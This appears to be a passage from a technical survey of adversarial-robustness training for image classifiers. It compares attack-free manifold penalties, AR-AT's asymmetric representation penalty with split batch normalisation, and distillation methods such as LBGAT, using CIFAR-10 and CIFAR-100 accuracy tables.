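
Belkin and colleagues estimated it from pairs of neighbouring data points, because the difference between two neighbours depends on the slope. If the image xⱼ lies close to xᵢ on the manifold, then

f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ) ≈ ∇ᴍf(xᵢ) · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Suppose the neighbours of xᵢ are spread evenly over the manifold's k directions at a distance r. The squared difference then averages ‖∇ᴍf(xᵢ)‖² · r²/k, which is proportional to the squared slope. Since this works only for close neighbours, each pair gets a weight that falls quickly with distance:

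Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / s)

penalty = (1/N²) Σ Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

Here N is the number of images and s determines which distances count as close. The images can be treated as the nodes of a graph, with the weights as the strengths of the links between them. Let D be the diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength, and let L = D − W, the graph Laplacian. The penalty then equals 2fᵀLf / N², where f is now the list of the function's values at the N images. If the images are evenly distributed over the manifold, the penalty approaches the integral, up to a constant factor, as N grows and s shrinks.

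Photographs are too far apart for this to work well. Suppose the nearest other image is 10 units away and √s is 3.5. That pair has a weight of exp(−8.2), or about 0.0003, so the penalty hardly constrains the network. Jin and Rinard therefore replace each image with several randomly perturbed copies. Two copies that are 3.5 apart have a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37, over a thousand times larger. The penalty then comes almost entirely from pairs of copies of the same image.

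Jin and Rinard sketch a proof that the resampled Laplacian has the same limit as the original one, but the proof requires the perturbation size ε to shrink to zero, and in training it grows to 8/255. As with the FONTS letters, random noise points almost entirely off the manifold. Even if the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate, only 0.8% of the noise's squared length lies along it. The penalty therefore mostly measures how f varies across the whole input space, which Belkin and colleagues had covered with a separate term, rather than how smooth f is along the manifold. This suits a defence against attacks that leave the manifold.

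### Opposite corners

For each image, training draws a random vector ρ whose entries are all +ε or −ε and forms two copies:

x⁺ = x + ρ and x⁻ = x − ρ

These are opposite corners of the box of permitted perturbations. They are always 2ε√n apart, where n is the number of pixel values, so every pair has the same weight and W can be dropped. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the distance is 3.5. The output term is the squared distance between the logits of the two copies:

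‖f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)‖²

Like logit pairing, this method penalises a difference between logits, but it compares two noisy copies of an image, neither of them adversarial, and uses the clean image only in the classification loss. It also differs from ordinary training on noisy images, where the network is trained to label each noisy copy correctly. Jin and Rinard found that ordinary noise training could even reduce robustness.

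### Counting the units that switch

The other term concerns the hidden units. Because of the rectifier, each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input. The Hamming distance between x⁺ and x⁻ is the number of units that are on for one copy and off for the other. If it is zero for every pair of points in the box, the network is linear throughout the box.

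A count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot reduce it directly. Jin and Rinard replace it with a smooth approximation. If a unit receives the value z⁺ for one copy and z⁻ for the other, before the rectifier, it contributes

|tanh(αz⁺) − tanh(αz⁻)|, with α = 8

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat except around zero. Values of 0.05 and −0.05 contribute 0.76 because the unit switches between on and off, while values of 1.1 and 1.0, which are just as far apart, contribute less than a millionth. The Hamming term therefore penalises differences in activation across all hidden layers, except in units that are firmly on or firmly off for both copies.

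Corners are useful because they enclose the box, so if they all have the same units switched on, every point inside does too. An upper limit on the Hamming distance between corners does not always hold inside, although Jin and Rinard claim that it does. Any two corners of a tetrahedron, for example, can differ in two units while the centre differs from each corner in three. Training also uses only one of the 2³⁰⁷¹ possible pairs per image in each pass through the data.

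The total loss is

L(θ, x, y) + λ₁ · output term + λ₂ · Hamming term + weight decay

(Jin and Rinard write γ for the weights, and both λ₁ and λ₂ rise tenfold during training.)

### A first version that failed

In the first version, the output term compared different images from the same batch, and only the Hamming term used corners. Jin and Rinard reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 90.91% on clean images and 70.08% under PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts, both higher than for any defence they compared it with. They released a trained model in the code repository *adversarial regularization* (2020) and invited others to attack it. Its accuracy was 72.13% under 20 steps of PGD and 71.22% under 200, so more steps seemed to make little difference.

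AutoAttack reduced the model's robust accuracy to 1.35%, according to Croce and Hein's online list of evaluated defences. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, reduced it to 0.89% with an attack that learns which starting directions work against a given model. The small gap between the 20-step and 200-step results had been misleading because both runs followed uninformative gradients.

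The between-image term may have caused this. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about nine in ten random pairs of images come from different classes. Pulling their logits together keeps all logits small, as logit squeezing does. Logit squeezing also looked robust until Mosbach and colleagues tested it with a stronger attack.

### Results of the revised version

The revised version uses corners for both terms. The table compares it with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

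| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.04% (a similar model) |
| Output and Hamming terms | 69.95% | 40.54% | 36.90% |
| Output term only | 34.74% | 20.11% | not reported |
| Hamming term only | 90.24% | 24.87% | not reported |
| First version, released model | 90.84% | 71.22% | 1.35% |

AutoAttack lowered the revised model's accuracy by only 3.6 points, so most of its robustness appears to be real. But with the penalty, clean accuracy was 17 points lower than with adversarial training, and robust accuracy was also lower.

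The output term seems to determine how many correctly classified images stay correct under attack, while adding the Hamming term doubles the number of correct answers. It is less clear why. With the output term alone or with both terms, 58% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under PGD, compared with 28% with the Hamming term alone. The Hamming-only result should be treated with caution, because the first version had similar clean accuracy and a much better PGD score but almost no real robustness.

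Jin and Rinard trained the model in three hours on one GPU, against 80 hours for standard PGD training. Not running an attack explains only a small part of this difference. Each step processes three images (the original and two copies), so it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, while seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much. The rest must come from differences in the networks, the number of epochs or the hardware.

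One-step adversarial training is a tougher comparison, since each step can take as little computation as two ordinary training steps. In Croce and Hein's list, an 18-layer network that Wong and colleagues trained this way has 83.34% accuracy on clean images and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Jin and Rinard's network, also with 18 layers, is 13 points less accurate on clean images and 6 points less accurate under attack.

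Random noise has the advantage of not tailoring the network to one kind of attack. The same model kept 57.53% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, and 66.02% under a Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between nearby pixels. Maini and colleagues, who trained against several kinds of perturbation at once, reached 66.0% in the Euclidean test, with 81.7% clean accuracy.

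### Proving robustness on a small network

If a network is small enough, a solver can determine whether any permitted perturbation changes its prediction. The solver treats each hidden unit's on-or-off state as a variable and searches the combinations that can occur within the box. The Hamming term also speeds up this search, because it reduces the number of units that can switch and so leaves fewer combinations to check.

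Jin and Rinard trained a network with two small convolutional layers and 128 further hidden units, and gave the solver up to two minutes per image. The solver proved that the network correctly classified 21.04% of the test images under every perturbation of up to 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 25.56%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures. Gradient masking cannot inflate the proven accuracy, so this is the firmest evidence that a penalty computed from random noise can protect against worst-case attacks.

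Verified accuracy is still low. Clean accuracy was 36.66%, and a classifier that gave every image the same label would have 10% verified accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had reached 20.27% verified accuracy with nearly the same network, using PGD in training. Jin and Rinard called their result state of the art, although their table lists 32.04% for Gowal and colleagues, who trained a network specifically to make such guarantees easy to compute.

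### Average smoothness and worst-case stability

Jin and Rinard concede that their penalty makes a network smooth on average, while stability depends on the worst perturbation. They give two reasons to expect smoothness to help with stability. A perfectly smooth function is constant along the manifold and therefore perfectly stable, and the two properties converge as ε approaches zero. But a constant function is useless as a classifier, and an ε of 8/255 is not close to zero for this purpose.

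The size of the gap is easy to work out for a linear function. Let g be the gradient of one logit with respect to the n pixel values. A random corner changes the logit by about ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. An attacker chooses every sign to match the gradient and changes the logit by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If the entries of g follow a bell curve, the ratio is

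‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ ≈ √(2n/π) ≈ 44 for n = 3,072

The attack is therefore about 44 times as effective as random noise of the same size. The ratio can never exceed √n, or 55, so a low enough average limits the worst case. But the penalty has to push the average response far below the level at which noise would do any harm. This probably explains much of the loss in clean accuracy, because the network also becomes less sensitive to differences that matter for classification. The limit applies only where the network is linear, which may be why the Hamming term helps.

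### Modelling where the data lie

Jin and Rinard's noise treats all directions alike. A penalty that used a model of the data could be more selective. *Manifold Adversarial Training* (MAT), described by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Manifold Adversarial Learning*, models the activations of the last hidden layer as a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class. It penalises the KL divergence between the mixture descriptions of the clean and perturbed inputs, plus the divergence between their output probabilities. Unlike MRnet's penalty, MAT also includes a term that pulls each activation towards the centre of its class.

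MAT still uses an attack, though one that needs little computation. Like TRADES, it starts from a tiny random shift, but it computes only one gradient there and uses it as the direction of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, MAT reached 95.60% clean accuracy, against 94.19% for a similar method that compares only outputs and 93.24% for the baseline. The experiments do not separate the effect of the activation penalty from that of the pull towards class centres. They test robustness only with FGSM and a similar attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, so they do not show whether MAT resists PGD.

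Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, model the distribution of the inputs instead and need no search. They first estimate the score s(x), the direction in which the density of the data rises fastest. Near a thin manifold, the score points roughly at right angles to it. Their penalty is

(Δf(x) + s(x) · ∇f(x))²

where f is a single output, such as the probability of the predicted class, and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. The part s · ∇f measures how strongly f reacts to leaving the manifold. In a test on a known sphere, a simpler version without Δf reduced the slope off the surface from 0.827 to 0.055, while the slope along it hardly changed (6.217 to 6.117). This is close to what the manifold argument calls for.

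On real images, knowing the direction helped only slightly. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common defects such as blur from 73.36% to 81.78%, but penalising the slope equally in all directions raised it to 81.39%. For adversarial attacks, Kozyra and Reinert tested the penalty only when added to adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points on average without data augmentation, but with the usual random crops and flips it lowered TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and its clean accuracy by 12.2 points.

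### Finding the sensitive directions without a search

Other attack-free penalties measure the network's local shape through gradients with respect to the input. One from 2019 penalises curvature, or how fast the loss gradient changes around an image. In Croce and Hein's list, a network trained with it has 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are better than Jin and Rinard's, but the network is larger. Qin and colleagues penalise departures from linearity but keep a short attack to find where those departures are largest. Their network, also larger than Jin and Rinard's, has 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.84% under AutoAttack.

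*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) also avoids input gradients. At each hidden layer, the method subtracts the values before the rectifier from the values after it, σ(z) − z, and passes the result through the remaining layers without their rectifiers. This gives one vector of logit changes per layer. The penalty grows when adding a random multiple of such a vector to the logits would change the prediction.

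Passing the same differences backwards through the earlier layers gives directions in the input space. A digit classifier with 784 input dimensions had seven such directions. Removing them from AutoAttack's perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.42%. A few directions therefore account for much of the attack's success, and random noise seldom points along them.

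Training with this penalty took as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's length, and as robust as one trained with three steps up to 2%. At 2%, an undefended network still had 98.63% accuracy, compared with 98.97% with the penalty, so there was little room for improvement. At 15%, accuracy was 60.33% with the penalty and 76.03% with 40-step training. Jin and Rinard expected such a decline because their directions describe the network only near the clean image, before many units have switched. They tested the method only on MNIST, where all the networks had at least 99.4% clean accuracy, so the results don't show whether it would avoid the usual loss of clean accuracy on harder images.

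## AR-AT: why a plain penalty costs accuracy, and a repair

Jin and Rinard avoided attacks during training and ended up 17 points below adversarial training on clean images. Waseda and colleagues kept a strong attack and looked for the reasons why the penalty itself lowers clean accuracy. They trained on ten-step PGD examples with changes of up to 8/255 and started from a plain loss:

α · L(θ, x′, y) + β · L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(z, z′)

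Here z and z′ are the clean and adversarial activations of a late layer, D is the cosine distance, and α and β weight the two classification losses. Waseda and colleagues write γ instead of λ. Unlike MRnet, the network learns labels from both clean and adversarial images.

With this loss, ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, reached 82.93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.50% under AutoAttack. The same network reached 83.77% and 42.42% with ordinary adversarial training. The plain loss gained four points of robust accuracy but lost almost one point of clean accuracy, even though it also trains on clean images. Waseda and colleagues blamed gradient conflict and mixed normalisation statistics. Their repaired method is asymmetrically representation-regularized adversarial training (AR-AT).

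### Gradient conflict

Each update adds the penalty's gradient to that of the classification losses. Where the two gradients have opposite signs for a parameter, changing it to lower one loss raises the other. Under the plain penalty, more than 40% of the network's parameters received opposing gradients, and the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.06.

Two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and disagree on about half of the parameters. The plain penalty as a whole is therefore better described as failing to help classification than as working against it. The share of parameters in disagreement stayed at around 50% when Waseda and colleagues varied the batch size, so the lack of agreement isn't just noise from small batches.

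The conflict becomes clear once the penalty's gradient is split in two:

∇D(z, z′) = ∇D(z′, sg(z)) + ∇D(sg(z′), z)

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats an activation as a constant. The term with sg(z) pulls the adversarial activation towards the clean one. The term with sg(z′) pulls the clean activation towards the adversarial one, as in the two-unit example for MRnet. Waseda and colleagues found that this second pull conflicted strongly with classification. When they removed it, the average similarity rose to 0.68. They argue that the adversarial activation contains the attack's damage, so pulling the clean activation towards it spreads that damage to ordinary images.

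The two activations come from the same weights, however, so neither pull can move one of them alone. Take a single unit with weights w = (0.6, −0.4) and an image of two pixels, x = (1.0, 0.5). Its activation is w · x = 0.4. If a high activation favours the correct class, an attack of size 0.1 produces x′ = (0.9, 0.6) and lowers the activation to 0.3. With half the squared difference as the penalty and δ = x′ − x, the gradients with respect to w are

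pull on the perturbed activation: (w · δ) x′ = (−0.09, −0.06)

pull on the clean activation: −(w · δ) x = (0.10, 0.05)

both together: (w · δ) δ = (0.01, −0.01)

The table shows the activations after one step of size 1 against each gradient.

| Pull used in the update | Clean activation | Perturbed activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| On the perturbed activation only | 0.520 | 0.417 | 0.103 |
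| On the clean activation only | 0.275 | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| Both (plain penalty) | 0.395 | 0.297 | 0.098 |

The clean and perturbed images are nearly identical, so any change to w moves both activations by similar amounts. The pull on the perturbed activation raises both, which helps classification, while the pull on the clean activation lowers both, in the direction of the attack. The two pulls almost cancel, leaving a small step that narrows the difference between the activations. This matches the measurements, in which the first pull agrees with the classification objective, the second conflicts with it, and their sum has almost no similarity to it.

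The example also suggests that a stop-gradient penalty acts partly as an extra classification loss. The penalty does not always bring the activations closer, since here the difference grew slightly. The example is only a guide, because real networks have many layers and AR-AT uses cosine distance. But Waseda and colleagues also observed a larger distance between clean and adversarial activations when they added the stop-gradient.

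These measurements compare the penalty with the sum of the clean and adversarial classification losses, so they cannot reveal a conflict between those two losses. Removing one of the penalty's two pulls does not remove that conflict, which *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) examines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Mixed normalisation statistics

ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the output u of each filter to

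s · (u − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u over the current batch, and s and b are a scale and a shift that the network learns. Training also keeps running averages of μ and σ for use at test time. Suppose a filter's output averages 1.0 on clean images and 0.6 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0.8, which fits neither group.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) had already argued that such mixing could harm performance, and gave adversarial images a second set of normalisation layers. AR-AT adopts this split during training, so clean and adversarial images pass through separate normalisation layers but share all other weights. Waseda and colleagues found that after the split, the running means varied less for clean images and did not vary more for adversarial ones.

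*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) describes an earlier version of this approach, in which clean test images should go through one set of layers and adversarial images through the other. But a defender doesn't know which kind an image is, so AR-AT uses the layers trained on adversarial images for every test image. In one AR-AT network, these layers gave 87.93% accuracy on clean images and 52.13% under 20-step PGD. Switching to the layers trained on clean images, with the rest of the network unchanged, gave 92.84% and 1.98%.

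However, mixed statistics may not be the main reason the split works. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, a different group from those behind MPAT and TRADES) separated the statistics (μ and σ) from the learned scale and shift (s and b). They trained ResNet-18 on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images without a distance penalty. The table gives their results at 8/255. Where they had split a part, the results use the version for adversarial images.

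| Normalisation | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Separate statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Separate scale and shift only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Everything separate | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |

At this perturbation size, separating either the statistics or the scales and shifts restores most of the robustness. At 16/255, separate statistics alone gave 10.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but separate scales and shifts alone gave 23.43%, about as much as the full split. Zhang and colleagues also found that the statistics of clean and adversarial images were nearly identical when computed with the same scale and shift. They concluded that the network benefits from having some weights for each of its two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness.

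This matters for transformers, the networks behind most language models. They usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each input, so clean and adversarial statistics cannot mix. Waseda and colleagues therefore note that their repair may not apply directly to transformers, and they leave an adapted version to future work. But layer normalisation also has a learned scale and shift. If these account for most of the repair's benefit, giving a transformer a separate scale and shift for clean and adversarial inputs might still help.

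### The predictor

AR-AT's last repair is a small network q, the predictor, which takes the adversarial activation and tries to predict the clean one:

λ · D(q(z′), sg(z))

The predictor has two linear layers, with a quarter as many units between them as there are activations, so 128 units for the 512 activations at the end of ResNet-18. Waseda and colleagues borrowed the design from SimSiam, a method for learning from images without labels. The predictor is used only in the penalty, so the finished classifier doesn't need it.

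The attack changes as the network learns, and z′ changes with it. Waseda and colleagues expected the predictor to absorb some of these changes, so that the penalty would disturb the classifier's own weights less. Their measurements support this. With the predictor, adversarial activations changed less from one epoch to the next, and the gradient of the loss was smaller.

The predictor also makes the penalty less strict. If an attack shifted the activations consistently, q could learn to undo the shift, so z′ would not have to equal z. The network could then keep some of the differences that the plain penalty removes. Waseda and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

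### What each repair adds

The table shows the effect of adding the repairs to the plain penalty on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
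| Split normalisation only | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Stop-gradient and split normalisation | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |
| Both, with predictor | 87.23% | 49.30% | 0.52 |

The stop-gradient alone gave the highest gradient similarity but the lowest clean and robust accuracy, so removing the conflict was not enough. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to the weaker penalty, which lets clean and adversarial activations diverge and worsens their shared statistics. With split normalisation, the stop-gradient added 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy. However, the stop-gradient did help by itself for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

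The predictor's benefit depends on the other repairs too. With split normalisation but no stop-gradient, adding the predictor slightly lowered both clean accuracy (from 84.35% to 84.07%) and accuracy under 20-step PGD (from 51.34% to 50.79%). On CIFAR-100, adding it to the other two repairs raised clean accuracy only from 67.04% to 67.64%. Its effect on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because the paper reports clean accuracy with all three repairs as 87.23% in one table and 86.29% in another. The predictor's gain is 1.7 points using the first figure and 0.8 using the second.

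All of these runs use the penalty, since the appendices vary λ from 10 to 120 but never set it to zero. The closest substitute for a run without it is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the same architecture, dataset and perturbation size but slightly different training settings. With split normalisation and no penalty, their network had 82.77% clean accuracy and 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. With split normalisation and the plain penalty, Waseda and colleagues' network was 1.6 points higher on clean accuracy and 1.8 points higher under AutoAttack. With the stop-gradient as well, it was 2.7 and 3.1 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' network. The penalty therefore probably helps, but the differences are small enough for training settings to explain part of them.

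With shared normalisation, the penalty makes a much larger difference. The network had 88.06% clean accuracy and 7.03% accuracy under AutoAttack without a penalty, and 82.93% and 46.50% with the plain penalty. Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled version of this comparison at 16/255, with a KL penalty on the outputs. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86%. The network with split normalisation and no penalty did worse on both measures, with 22.51% under AutoAttack and 61.84% clean accuracy. A distance penalty and split normalisation can thus partly replace each other, which is another reason to run AR-AT with λ at zero.

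### When activations are too similar

Robustness does not come simply from keeping clean and adversarial activations close, since AR-AT leaves them further apart than the plain penalty does and is still more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations in the last hidden layer. It was 0.9985 (an angle of about 3 degrees) with the plain penalty, the highest of all the methods they compared, and 0.9450 (about 19 degrees) with AR-AT.

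The plain penalty may have made all activations more similar, including those of different classes. MRnet's penalty has the same risk. Waseda and colleagues plotted the activations of 2,000 clean test images in two dimensions and found the classes less distinct under the plain penalty than under AR-AT. Such plots can distort distances, so measuring the distances between classes directly would give stronger evidence.

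Ordinary adversarial training, which has no penalty, had a similarity of 0.9423, almost the same as AR-AT. TRADES had a higher similarity, 0.9693, but lower clean accuracy than either. AR-AT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training therefore can't come from closer activations in this layer, at least as measured by cosine similarity. A network can tolerate a larger difference between clean and perturbed activations when its classes are well separated than when they are close together.

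### Results of the full method

The full method penalises several layers, with a predictor for each, and averages the distances across layers. It also sets α and β automatically during training. Waseda and colleagues compared four choices of layers on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 has four stages, and WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, has three. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

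| Penalised layers | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 86.28 / 51.78% | 88.87 / 52.50% |
| Ends of the last two stages | 87.35 / 52.27% | 88.95 / 50.74% |
| Every block in the last stage | 87.16 / 52.27% | 89.50 / 51.76% |
| Every rectifier output in the last stage | 87.93 / 52.13% | 90.81 / 52.72% |

Penalising every rectifier output in the last stage gave both networks their best clean accuracy, 1.7 and 1.9 points higher than penalising the last hidden layer alone. It changed robust accuracy by less than half a point. Waseda and colleagues made this the default but acknowledge that it is unclear which layers to choose in a new architecture.

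The next table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for the full method and other defences. The figures for AR-AT are averages over five runs. Weight averaging replaces the network's final weights with the average of its weights from many points in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
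| Adversarial training | 83.77 / 42.42% | 86.06 / 46.26% | 55.82 / 19.50% | 59.83 / 23.94% |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54% | 84.33 / 51.75% | 54.74 / 23.60% | 57.61 / 26.88% |
| MART | 82.15 / 47.83% | 86.10 / 49.11% | 54.54 / 26.04% | 57.75 / 24.89% |
| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02% | 90.89 / 50.77% | 67.51 / 23.38% | 72.51 / 24.18% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 / 50.28% | 90.06 / 54.03% | 67.17 / 24.36% | 72.37 / 27.31% |

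AR-AT's clean accuracy is about 6.6 points higher than TRADES's on CIFAR-10 and 13 to 15 points higher on CIFAR-100. It doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since ordinary training still gives higher clean accuracy (94.17% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, according to Waseda and colleagues).

AR-AT does less well on robust accuracy. Without weight averaging, it is less robust than TRADES in three of the four columns, by up to 2.7 points. Weight averaging puts it ahead of TRADES in all four, but the baselines in the table don't use weight averaging. MART still has the highest robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

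Some of the baselines may also be weak. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and got 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, the latter 4.3 points higher than in the table. They kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD during training, which may explain some of the difference. AR-AT beats this baseline by 4.9 points in clean accuracy and 2.3 points in robust accuracy, down from 6.6 in the table. They also list ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging at 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy, for a slightly different 18-layer network. AR-AT with weight averaging is 2.9 points better than this on clean images and 0.4 points better under attack.

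Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which weights the two equally. By this measure, AR-AT with weight averaging ranks first for WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 144.09. A version of TRADES that also perturbs the weights and adds randomness to them during training comes second with 143.20. The TRADES version has 57.10% robust accuracy, three points more than AR-AT, so it is the better choice for a defender who cares mainly about attacks.

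Training with a larger perturbation limit makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images, so it is more informative to compare methods at equal robustness. AR-AT trained at 9/255 reached 89.83% clean accuracy and 52.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES with weight perturbation, trained at 5/255, had almost the same robust accuracy (52.63%) but 87.76% clean accuracy. At this level of robustness, AR-AT therefore gains about two points on clean images, much less than its lead over plain TRADES.

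AR-AT also works on larger images. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 160 by 160 pixels, it had 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 53.98% for TRADES. MART was slightly more robust at 59.89% but had only 84.07% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, AR-AT had 92.10% clean and 68.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.91% and 65.93% for adversarial training of a similar network.

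A training step in AR-AT takes 15% longer than in ordinary adversarial training. TRADES takes 51% longer because its attack compares clean and perturbed outputs, whereas AR-AT's attack uses only the classification loss. AR-AT therefore has the same mismatch between attack and penalty as logit pairing, but this does not seem to have caused serious gradient masking. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was only about three points lower than under 20-step PGD.

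### Hidden activations compared with logits

The TRADES penalty can change both the clean and adversarial outputs, so the same repairs might help it. Waseda and colleagues found that this penalty also conflicted with the classification loss in many layers. Their variant, Asym-TRADES, adds a stop-gradient on the clean output, split normalisation and a classification loss on the adversarial images. They left out the predictor because they saw no point in passing ten logits through a narrower layer.

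| Training of ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Asym-TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Asym-TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Asym-TRADES without split normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% |

The repairs raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 4.4 points at the same robustness. Most of this gain required both the stop-gradient and the split, as it did when the penalty was on hidden activations.

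Waseda and colleagues conclude that penalising hidden activations can work better than penalising outputs, and suggest that earlier layers contain more varied information than the logits. But the full AR-AT also has predictors and penalises several layers. With only the stop-gradient and split normalisation, and a penalty on just the last hidden layer, it had 85.51% clean accuracy and 49.30% under AutoAttack. Asym-TRADES, which penalises the outputs, is within a point on both measures, so moving the penalty to the last hidden layer makes little difference by itself. Hidden layers seem to help because there are more of them to penalise and a predictor can be added.

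### Letting activations change

Wang and colleagues question the goal of keeping activations the same. They argue that a network should register a perturbation as long as its answer stays the same. For Δ = x′ − x, their ideal is that the activations h of every layer change in proportion to the perturbation:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x′) − h(x)) for every μ between 0 and 1

Here μ is a fraction of the perturbation. The definition allows activations to change but doesn't require it, because the condition also holds when they don't change at all and both sides are zero.

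Their method, RAAT, doesn't enforce the equation directly. It takes two randomly altered versions of an image, such as different crops, x₁ and x₂, and attacks each. It then penalises the difference between

f(c · x₁′ + (1 − c) · x₂′) and c · f(x₁) + (1 − c) · f(x₂)

where c is a number between 0 and 1 and f gives the network's prediction. With c = 1, this compares the output for an adversarial image with the output for its clean original, as earlier output penalties do. In practice the method is closer to those penalties than its stated goal suggests.

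RAAT also uses smaller perturbations for training images near the decision boundary, which Wang and colleagues identified as correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could change to another class. Reducing the perturbations of these images had almost no effect on robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but reducing them for all other images greatly lowered robustness. If this holds for AR-AT too, some of its remaining loss of clean accuracy may come from the attacked images it trains on, and changing the penalty would not fix that part.

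On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, both lower than AR-AT's figures. A version of RAAT with weight averaging and other additions reached 82.76% and 51.65% on the slightly different 18-layer network, where a related method from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reached 82.63% and 51.00%. AR-AT with weight averaging is about four points better than these two on clean images and 0.7 to 1.4 points worse under attack. Wang and colleagues did not include AR-AT in their comparisons, so these figures come from separate experiments with different training settings.

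## Matching a separate, fixed network: LBGAT, ARREST and FARE

AR-AT takes its clean target from the network it is training, so the target changes with every update and gets worse if the network loses clean accuracy. A second network, trained normally, can provide a better target. It is accurate on clean images, and it doesn't need to be robust because it processes no others. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs or activations is called knowledge distillation.

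### LBGAT: copying the logits of a partner

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, started with a version called BGAT. They trained a network g on clean images and froze it. They then trained a robust network f to give each attacked image the logits that g gives the clean original:

‖f(x′) − g(x)‖²

This loss doesn't use labels, so f learns the classes only by matching g's logits. Logits carry more information than a label. For a photograph of a dog, they can show that the animal looks more like a cat than a truck.

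Their main method, LBGAT, trains both networks together:

‖f(x′) − g(x)‖² + L(g, x, y)

The added term is the partner's cross-entropy on clean images, so the partner is not fixed in LBGAT. The distance term pulls the partner's logits towards those of the robust network, while the cross-entropy keeps the partner accurate. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a frozen network's logits might not be the best target for robustness, and that a partner could learn a more suitable one.

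The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD for a WideResNet, with changes of up to 0.031 (almost 8/255).

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.82 / 52.87% | 60.90 / 27.46% |
| BGAT (frozen partner) | 89.00 / 55.40% | 67.72 / 30.20% |
| LBGAT (partner trained jointly) | 87.08 / 56.60% | 66.29 / 34.30% |

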